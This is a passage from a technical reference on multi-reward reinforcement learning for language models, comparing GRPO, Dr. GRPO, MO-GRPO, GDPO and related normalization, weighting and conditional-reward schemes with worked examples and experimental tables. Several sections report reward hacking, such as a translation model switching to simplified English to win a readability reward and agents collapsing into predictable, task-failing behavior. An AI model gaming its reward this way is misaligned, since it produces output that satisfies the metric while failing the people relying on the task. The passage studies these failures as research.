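where σₘ is the standard deviation of reward m, σ is that of the total, and Cₘ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. The covariance of two rewards is the average product of their deviations from their means.

The advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by σ, so its covariance with reward m is the total's covariance with reward m, divided by σ. Reward m itself contributes σₘ² to the total's covariance, and the other rewards contribute Cₘ. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing its covariance with reward m by σₘ gives their correlation.

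If the rewards are uncorrelated, Cₘ is zero and reward m's correlation with the advantage is σₘ/σ. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 0.20 and the second's is 0.98. In the worked example, the covariance is −1, so the correlation with the advantage is 0.99 for style and −0.83 for correctness, and training on that group would push correctness down.

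After separate normalization with equal weights, the correlation becomes

(1 + Zₘ) / √(M + Y),

where Zₘ is the sum of the reward's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Zₘ over all the rewards. For uncorrelated rewards, this is exactly 1/√M, or 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. In the worked example it is 0.23 for both rewards, which is low because they conflict but at least positive for each.

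Ichihara and colleagues state both results for unlimited group sizes. The formulas also hold within a finite group if the means, variances and covariances come from that group. Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation of the total, but this does not change the first formula, because a correlation does not depend on scale. Dr. GRPO therefore has the same domination problem as GRPO.

With three or more rewards, normalizing each one separately does not guarantee that they influence the advantage equally. Suppose two of three rewards are identical and the third is unrelated to them. The identical rewards each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third has a correlation of 0.45. Normalizing stops a reward from dominating because of its scale, but a quality measured by two rewards still has twice the influence.

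### The model that stopped writing Japanese

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward, then sums them with equal weights. Ichihara and colleagues first tested it on a bandit problem, in which a small network repeatedly chooses one of 50 options. Each option had a hidden quality, which three rewards measured with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. A tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second, so the two partly conflicted. With groups of eight, MO-GRPO found better options sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which improved the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all.

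The design of this test favors separate normalization. The reward with the largest variance was also the least accurate, so reducing its influence could only help. In a real run, a reward may vary a lot because the outputs really differ in what it measures.

In the translation experiments, which are closer to real use, the researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human one, and the other was jReadability, a readability score for Japanese. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training.

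| Model | Method | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Starting model | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | Starting model | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
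| Llama | Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model was the most extreme case and stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it returned a simplified English version. This scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and it still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. GRPO reinforced the English output because its summed reward was higher, 1.56 against 1.09.

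The last column warrants caution because Qwen's two training rewards hardly changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Either the translations improved in a way that neither reward measured, or the judge was responding to a superficial change.

Dr. GRPO did less damage than GRPO in Japanese, although the theorem gives both the same imbalance. The likely reason is that its updates were smaller. BLEURT and jReadability vary by a few tenths at most, so Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, produces advantages that are small compared with the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its advantages were larger in Chinese, where readability was scored with TRank, whose spread is more than ten times BLEURT's. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr.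 GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

Two further tests show that normalizing each reward within its group is not the only way to prevent reward hacking. When the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time, and preferred MO-GRPO's to the starting model's 74.0% of the time. In the other test, on Japanese, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used these values for every prompt. This also avoided reward hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing within each group.

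### GDPO and the batch step

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed the same separate normalization followed by batch normalization in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which was accepted at ICML 2026. Their argument, which differs from MO-GRPO's, is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with different combinations of rewards.

In *GDPO*'s example, a group has two outputs and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If output 1 earns neither reward and output 2 earns one, sum-then-normalize gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If output 2 earns both, the advantages are the same, although the gap in total reward is twice as large. Normalize-then-sum gives −0.7071 and 0.7071 in the first case, and −1.4142 and 1.4142 in the second. These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. The population version used elsewhere in this reference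 would give 1 and 2 in place of 0.7071 and 1.4142. The code on NVIDIA's *GDPO* project page uses PyTorch's default, which is the sample version.

In a group of two responses, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between the rewards, as Vojnovic and Yun showed for a single reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that removing the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, is enough to fix this. They reply that in larger groups, Dr. GRPO still produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO. But that number is a poor measure of a training signal, because adding random noise to the rewards would increase it too.

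Another example in the paper is also mistaken. If three outputs earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, all totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although the paper claims otherwise. Normalizing gives 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the opposite values for the second, so they cancel.

The batch step keeps the advantages at a constant scale however many rewards there are. Without it, the sum of the advantages from M uncorrelated rewards of equal weight would have a standard deviation of about √M, so four rewards would double the size of the updates. Subtracting the batch mean has no effect, because the advantages in each group already add up to zero. *MemCalib* (2026) leaves out the subtraction in its version of GDPO and divides by the root mean square over the batch, which gives the same result.

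The step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between rewards or between prompts. That number is smaller when more groups have zero variance, because all their advantages are zero. If three quarters of the groups have zero variance and the advantages in the rest have a variance of 1, the standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, and the step doubles the remaining advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that runs without the step occasionally failed to converge.

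### Tool calling and coding

For tool calling, a model has to select functions and fill in their parameters. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per question. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the calls with reference calls. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs:

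| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Starting model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | Starting model | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO led on both measures for both models, with accuracy 2.6 points higher for the smaller model and 1.7 points higher for the larger. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so its variance is likely to dominate the combined advantage. The comparison does not include a run with the correctness reward divided by six, which would have shown how much of GDPO's lead comes from scale.

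The 0% for format must instead come from how groups are weighted relative to each other, because GRPO gives the two rewards the same balance within any one group with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all four outputs in a group have the same correctness reward and two of them have the right format. With the division, the two with the right format get an advantage of 1 and the other two get −1. Without it, they get 0.5 and −0.5, while the advantages are about six times as large in a group whose correctness rewards are split between 3 and −3. Groups whose outputs differ only in format then have little influence on the batch.

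For coding, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for 400 steps with 16 outputs per problem. One reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The second was a conditional reward, given only if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens and the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Each cell lists the percentage for GRPO first, then for GDPO. Higher is better for tests passed, and lower is better for the other columns.

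| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards | Too long, two rewards | Bugs, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Too long, three rewards | Bugs, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 / 68.3 | 5.2 / 5.0 | 25.0 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 11.2 / 8.5 | 20.3 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 65.8 | 14.2 / 14.3 | 14.1 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 19.3 / 15.8 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 / 71.2 | 18.1 / 18.4 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 69.4 | 16.9 / 13.6 | 2.5 / 1.8 |
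| Taco | 45.1 / 48.4 | 11.8 / 10.8 | 37.7 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 45.1 | 14.7 / 10.6 | 30.0 / 28.0 |

This table does not fully support the abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO." With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on every benchmark but exceeded the length limit slightly more often on two of them. With three rewards, it produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on every benchmark, but passed more tests only on Taco. It tied with GRPO on tests passed on CodeContests and passed slightly fewer on the other two benchmarks.

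Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's average share of tests passed from 63.4% to 62.0%, while GRPO's rose from 60.9% to 61.9%. GDPO's drop may be a side effect of normalizing each reward separately to give it equal influence, since each added reward then leaves a smaller share for the existing ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared the methods on mathematics with a length limit, where the choice of weights matters most, so those results are in the next section's discussion of priorities.

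### What other teams found

The largest reported benefit comes from image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three rewards between 0 and 1, which measured how many of a caption's claims were correct, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it read. Normalizing each reward separately and adding a batch step raised the model's score on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. Summing the rewards before normalizing lowered the score from 43.3 to 38.0, and the model also did worse than before training on the other two benchmarks.

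Rewards with the same range can still have different spreads within a group. In the run that summed the rewards, the average caption also shrank from 131 to 96 on the researchers' length measure. Shorter captions contain fewer claims and so fewer mistakes, which suggests the correctness reward outweighed the coverage reward. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the failure to GRPO's difficulty learning from fine-grained signals.

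*Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalizing each reward before summing with summing first, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds. With separate normalization, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% and stayed near that level. With summing first, accuracy peaked early at a lower level and then declined. For image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a reward for following the prompt with PickScore, which predicts human preferences. Training FLUX.1-dev on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

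Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems using seven weighted rewards and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model size | Starting model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
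| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GRPO and GDPO perform almost equally except with the largest model, where GDPO leads by 1.6 points. The results are probably close because reward scale was less of a problem to begin with. All seven rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers had chosen the weights for the sum, with 0.60 for passing all tests and 0.05 for each of the simplest checks.

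Their own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the plain sum of the rewards and subtracts its mean, but divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. All outputs in a group share this divisor, so it changes how much the group counts but not the balance between rewards. In the worked example, CorrGRPO would still discourage both correct answers. It scored highest at every size, which suggests that developers don't need to normalize each reward separately to get good results if they have scaled the rewards sensibly. However, the main coding comparison has no run that simply omits the division, so part of CorrGRPO's lead could come from the different size of its updates.

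*What Broke & Why* reports a negative result for GDPO, based on four runs, in a chapter titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". Its single author worked with one or a few GPUs.

### Equal totals, unequal advantages

If a developer wants to maximize the sum of the rewards, two outputs with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. Summing the rewards before normalizing guarantees this within a group, but normalizing each reward before summing does not.

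Suppose four outputs earn 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the second.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum-then-normalize | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Normalize-then-sum | −0.42 | −0.42 | 1.58 | −0.73 |

Outputs 1 and 4 both total 1, but normalize-then-sum gives them −0.42 and −0.73, because dividing by σ makes the effective weight of a reward w/σ. The first reward has a standard deviation of 0.43 and the second 0.5, so each point counts 2.31 times in the first and twice in the second. Output 4 scores lower because its point comes from the second reward.

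The exchange rate also varies by prompt. If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the group's outputs receive a 1, its effective weight is w/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2w when half the outputs receive a 1, 3.02w when seven of eight do and 4.13w when 15 of 16 do. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which also varies by prompt, but this rescales all the rewards by the same factor, so the exchange rate between them stays fixed.

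Normalizing each reward before summing can do harm when a reward barely differs within a group. Suppose the correctness rewards are again 1, 0, 1 and 0, but the style scores are 5.00, 5.03, 5.01 and 5.02. These style scores normalize to the same values as 2, 8, 4 and 6, so the advantages are again −0.34, 0.34, 0.55 and −0.55. Training would discourage a correct answer because its style score was a few hundredths of a point lower. This is the illusory advantage from the Pref-GRPO work, affecting each reward separately. Summing first gives 0.99, −0.99, 1.01 and −1.01, which is what most developers would want.

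Supporters of separate normalization have several replies, one of which is that finer distinctions are useful in themselves. Ye and colleagues prove that under GRPO, with the other outputs fixed, an output's advantage depends only on its total reward, and they present this as a defect. The lay summary of *GDPO* similarly objects that an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one can get identical scores. This reply is weak. If the developer considers accuracy more important than brevity, the weights should reflect that, and the totals would then differ. If the totals do reflect what the developer wants, it is correct to treat the two answers alike.

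The raw sum of the rewards is rarely what anyone wants. Nobody decided that a point of jReadability should be worth a point of BLEURT, and the English "translation" shows what can happen when the units are accidental. A developer can put the rewards on sensible scales without normalizing each one separately, by dividing each reward by its own fixed number. In *MO-GRPO*, the run with fixed scales did almost as well as separate normalization.

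Ichihara and colleagues answer that fixed scales require a preliminary pass over some data, and that reward statistics differ between kinds of text. In their English-to-Japanese translation data, the standard deviations differ between domains by up to a factor of about two. The averages differ more, but these cancel if the developer still subtracts the group mean. Spreads can also change as the model improves, so a divisor chosen at the start may become unsuitable. A developer could update it by measuring each reward's spread over the whole batch, which would keep the exchange rate between rewards the same for all prompts in a step. Neither MO-GRPO's experiments nor GDPO's main ones test this.

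The changing weights can also be useful. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, GRPO's average update in very large groups is the gradient of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), so normalize-then-sum raises a weighted sum of these transformed success rates on each prompt. Improving a success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the sum before weighting, while improving one from 89% to 99% adds 0.48. A developer who wants to eliminate the last violations of a format or safety rule may prefer this greater emphasis on improvements near 100%. The emphasis is also consistent with GDPO's lower bug rates in coding, where most programs already ran without errors.

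The experiments provide moderate evidence that normalizing each reward separately works better than summing unscaled rewards. They provide only weak evidence that it works better than summing rewards the developer has put on suitable fixed scales. Rewards that rarely vary, or vary only through noise, are better candidates for a fixed scale than for separate normalization.

### Mixing a win rate with a pointwise score

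In one run, Pref-GRPO added CLIP as a second reward, combining win rates from a pairwise judge with pointwise scores for how well each image matches its text. Comparing all pairs and scoring each output takes G(G − 1)/2 + G calls, or 36 for a group of eight. Each reward model then gives one number per output, and the developer can combine the two sets in any of the ways above.

The difficulty is that the two rewards vary differently. Without ties, the win rates in a group always have a standard deviation of

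√((G + 1) / (12(G − 1))),

which is 0.37 for groups of four and 0.33 for groups of eight. A pointwise score has no such fixed spread, so it may dominate the sum on one prompt and have no effect on the next.

Suppose the judge ranks four images A, B, C and D from best to worst, so their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. On one prompt their text-match scores are 20, 24, 22 and 22, with a standard deviation of 1.41. On another, they are 21.99, 22.01, 22 and 22. The fixed-scale method in the table divides every score by 3.79, which reduces a standard deviation of 1.41 to 0.37, the same as that of the win rates. It then adds the two rewards and applies the GRPO formula.

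| Method | A, B, C, D with clear score gaps | A, B, C, D with nearly equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | −1.12, 1.61, −0.12, −0.37 | 1.32, 0.48, −0.45, −1.35 |
| Normalize-then-sum | −0.07, 1.86, −0.45, −1.34 | −0.07, 1.86, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Fixed scale, then sum-then-normalize | −0.06, 1.59, −0.38, −1.15 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

When the text-match scores differ clearly, the plain sum mostly follows them, and the judge's favorite gets the lowest advantage. Normalize-then-sum and the fixed scale balance the two rewards, so B gets the highest advantage because it does well on both. When the text-match scores are nearly equal, normalize-then-sum still gives the same advantages as before, so a difference of 0.01 cancels the judge's first place for A. With the fixed scale, the judge's scores determine the ranking in this case.

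Ties in the judge's verdicts cause the same problem. If A beats D and every other pair is a tie, counted as half a win each, the win rates are 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. Their standard deviation is only 0.12 because the judge saw little difference. Normalizing the win rates separately still gives A and D advantages of 1.41 and −1.41 from that reward, which are larger in magnitude than a strict ranking would give. For a mixture of this kind, it is therefore safer to start with a fixed divisor for the pointwise score and no separate normalization of the win rates, provided the developer first measures the score's typical spread within groups.

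## Setting priorities with weights and conditional rewards

The usual way to make one reward matter more than another is to give it a larger weight. But even with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.1 on style, the model may learn style first, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weight, and the less important reward may be much easier to earn.

### When the division cancels the weight

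Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, so their correctness rewards are all 0, and their style scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. With a style weight of w, the totals deviate from their mean by −0.2w, 0, 0 and 0.2w, and their standard deviation is 0.141w. Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation cancels w, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 whether w is 1 or 0.001. The same happens when all four answers are right.

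The weight does have the intended effect in groups where correctness varies. If the first and third answers are right and w is 0.1, the totals are 1.02, 0.04, 1.04 and 0.06, and the advantages are 0.98, −1.02, 1.02 and −0.98, so style makes almost no difference.

The effect of a weight therefore depends on how often the main reward varies within a group. If the model solves a question on 10% of its attempts, all four answers are wrong in 66% of groups. Those groups train the model on style alone, at full strength, and a lower style weight only affects the rest. With 16 answers per group, all answers are wrong in 19% of groups.

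The table shows the advantages of the first and last answers in the all-wrong group under three of the methods from the previous section.

| Method | Style weight 1 | Style weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | −1.41 and 1.41 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Sum without the standard deviation | −0.2 and 0.2 | −0.02 and 0.02 |
| Normalize-then-sum | −1.41 and 1.41 | −0.14 and 0.14 |

In normalize-then-sum, the weight keeps its effect because it multiplies the style advantages after the division. GDPO's batch step rescales all groups equally, so groups with only wrong answers keep their smaller share of the update. But if no group in the batch varies in correctness, the batch step restores the style advantages to full size.

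Discarding zero-variance groups helps only if the filter checks the variance of the right reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, a filter on correctness removes the group, but a filter on the total reward keeps it because the style scores make the totals differ.

Even when a weight takes effect, it may be a poor substitute for putting the rewards on a common scale. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on three rewards: text rendering, color accuracy and PickScore. Raising PickScore's weight from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved PickScore but lowered the other two rewards. Normalizing each reward separately, with equal weights, gave a higher PickScore than a weight of 4 did, and the best results on text and color.

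### Agents that learned to be predictable

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies how cancellation can affect a long training run. It compares 74 runs of language-model agents, most of them on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, and each group contained four attempts.

At every step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received λ times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so with λ = 0.1, the prediction reward could change the total reward by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

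Despite that bound, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward and the ordinary division by the standard deviation collapsed, whether the model had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 allowed steps and completing no tasks. The title refers to the old puzzle of why a mind that minimizes surprise, as some theories propose, would not simply stay in a dark room.

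When all attempts in a group fail, the task reward is constant, so the small prediction rewards determine the advantages. Training then favors predictable behavior, which leads to more failures and so to more groups in which every attempt fails.

Reducing λ did not help. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend as λ changed. Advantages could be that large because the software normalized over all the steps in a group, up to 200, which raises the maximum to about 14. Normalizing only four rewards could not produce such large values.

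The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies within the group. Here the agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action, which is ten times the largest possible prediction reward for a step at λ = 0.01. The penalty may account for part of the large advantages in that run, and the logs do not separate its effect from that of the prediction reward. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward because runs with only the penalty never collapsed.

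The next table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six validation checks, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| GRPO with a random reward of the same variance | 23.4% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups discarded | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately and capped | 31.2% |
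| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Wang recommends leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. This made the prediction reward harmless but not useful, since the run without that reward did just as well. The random reward did serious damage but didn't cause a complete collapse, which suggests that a complete collapse also requires a reward the model can learn to exploit.

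Separate normalization preserves the weight and prevented the collapse, but the run still lost 18 points. The size of the prediction reward's contribution does not explain the loss, since it was at most 0.077 in this run, compared with 0.098 in the harmless run without division. A plausible explanation is that separate normalization gives trivial differences in prediction the same influence as large ones.

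The timing of λ's reduction also matters. When Wang reduced λ gradually to zero, the 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed, and it began to decline while λ was 0.068. With a faster schedule, which removed the reward while the model was still improving, the model ended at 40.1%. No collapsed model recovered, even after Wang turned off the division.

This preprint by one independent researcher used a single random seed for most settings and a quarter of the usual training budget. The fall from 49.5% to 1.0% is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the partial remedies is less certain. The reward also failed on WebShop, a shopping simulation with graded scores, where no group consists entirely of outright failures. Near-cancellation is enough to cause trouble if the main reward varies little.

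### The easier reward comes first

A weight can fail to set priorities even when nothing cancels it. In the mathematics experiments in *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem.

Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models received nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps. Correctness fell during this phase and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. In the GRPO run with the smallest model, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

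The drawback was clearest on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The last column lists the share of responses over 4,000 tokens for the untrained model, GRPO and GDPO, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2% |
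| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1% |

AIME accuracy fell below the starting model's in all six runs, though it fell less with GDPO than with GRPO each time. On easier benchmarks, shorter responses reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with GRPO and to 93.9% with GDPO.

Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by only 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. At 0.25 the share rose clearly, but only to 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% with GDPO, so the weight had some effect, but both runs were still less accurate than the untrained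 model.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, and an example shows why the weight has to be so low. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time when it reasons at length and 30% of the time when it stays within the length limit. Long responses then get an average reward of 0.6, and short ones get 0.3 + w, where w is the weight on length. Long responses get the higher average reward only if w is below 0.3.

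In general, w must be smaller than the amount by which brevity reduces accuracy. If brevity lowers accuracy by five percentage points, w must be below 0.05, so a weight of 0.25 is five times too high. Normalization changes the exact threshold from prompt to prompt, but stopping early still almost guarantees the length reward and only makes a correct answer less likely.

A model sometimes learns the reward that looks harder first. In the tool-calling runs in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned the output format quickly only after that. These runs used the same two rewards as GDPO's tool-calling runs, and the larger scale of the correctness reward may have outweighed the difference in difficulty.

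### Paying the second reward only when the first is met

A conditional reward builds the priority into the reward itself. If r₁ is the more important reward and r₂ the less important one, the developer replaces r₂ with

r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold. For mathematics with a length limit, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct.

Suppose a group contains one correct short response, one correct long response and two wrong short ones. With both weights equal to 1, the advantages are:

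| Length reward and method | Correct, short | Correct, long | Each wrong, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sum-then-normalize | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Plain, normalize-then-sum | 1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| Conditional, sum-then-normalize | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Conditional, normalize-then-sum | 2.73 | 0.42 | −1.58 |

With the plain length reward, a correct long response gets no higher an advantage than a wrong short one. If each reward is normalized separately, the long response gets the lowest advantage in the group, because it is the only one over the limit. The conditional reward ranks both correct responses above both wrong ones, whether or not the rewards are normalized separately.

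Conditioning also raises the weight at which short responses get a higher average reward than long ones. In the example with 60% and 30% accuracy, a short response now averages a reward of 0.3 × (1 + w) instead of 0.3 + w, so it beats a long one only if w is above 1, up from 0.3 without conditioning. In groups where every answer is wrong, both rewards are zero, so the cancellation problem disappears. In groups where every answer is right, length still produces full-size advantages at any weight, but there the developer usually wants the shorter answer.

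Liu and colleagues tested the conditional reward on DeepSeek-R1-7B at four weights. Each cell lists AIME accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit, both in percent. The untrained model had an accuracy of 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
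| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

At equal weights, the conditional reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. At 57.7%, the GDPO model was more accurate than the untrained model and produced far fewer overlong responses. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but averages over five benchmarks show the same pattern. With GDPO and equal weights, the conditional reward raised the average from 68.8% to 70.4% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 4.9%.

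Under the looser limit, GRPO's average accuracy across five benchmarks stayed at 68.3% with a weight of 1.0 but reached 70.4% with a weight of 0.5, the same as GDPO at 1.0. Liu and colleagues' statement that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into better accuracy is therefore true at 1.0 but not at 0.5. GDPO still offered the better trade-off, because 4.9% of its responses were overlong at that accuracy, compared with 17.1% of GRPO's.

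They also say that weights have more predictable effects once the length reward is conditional. The GRPO results support this: the share of responses over the length limit rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length reward's weight is reduced. But with GDPO, the share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changes, and AIME accuracy does not improve.

The drawback of conditioning is that the second reward gives no signal until an output meets the first. A wrong response of 8,000 tokens gets the same reward as a wrong response of 500, so nothing discourages long failures. This probably explains much of the rise in overlong AIME responses, since the model fails on AIME so often. If every response has to fit a fixed computing budget, making the length reward depend on correctness is the wrong design.

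The lack of signal is worst when the model rarely meets the first requirement. If 5% of responses are correct, only 19% of groups of four contain a correct one, compared with 56% of groups of 16. The model learns nothing about the second reward from the other groups. A lower threshold helps if the first reward is graded. For code, a developer could require half the tests to pass at first, and all of them later.

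The formula also assumes that the second reward is never negative. If style scores range from −3 to 3, an output that misses the threshold gets 0, which is higher than the −2 a correct but clumsy answer might get. Adding 3 to every style score before applying the condition fixes this.

### Weights that change during training

Several teams adjust the weights during training because models learn some rewards sooner than others. Their methods differ mainly in how they decide which rewards the model can still learn from.

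Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, compute new weights for every group of generated videos. For reward j, they first calculate a utility

gⱼ = h(meanⱼ − τⱼ) + β × (Sⱼ − Sⱼ₊₁),

where h is a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid, τⱼ is a quality threshold and β is a constant. S measures how unevenly a reward is spread over the group. It is 0 if all G videos score the same and 1 if only one scores above zero. Each reward's weight is exp(gⱼ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the rewards. A reward therefore gains weight if the group does well on it and if it separates the videos better than the next reward on the developer's list.

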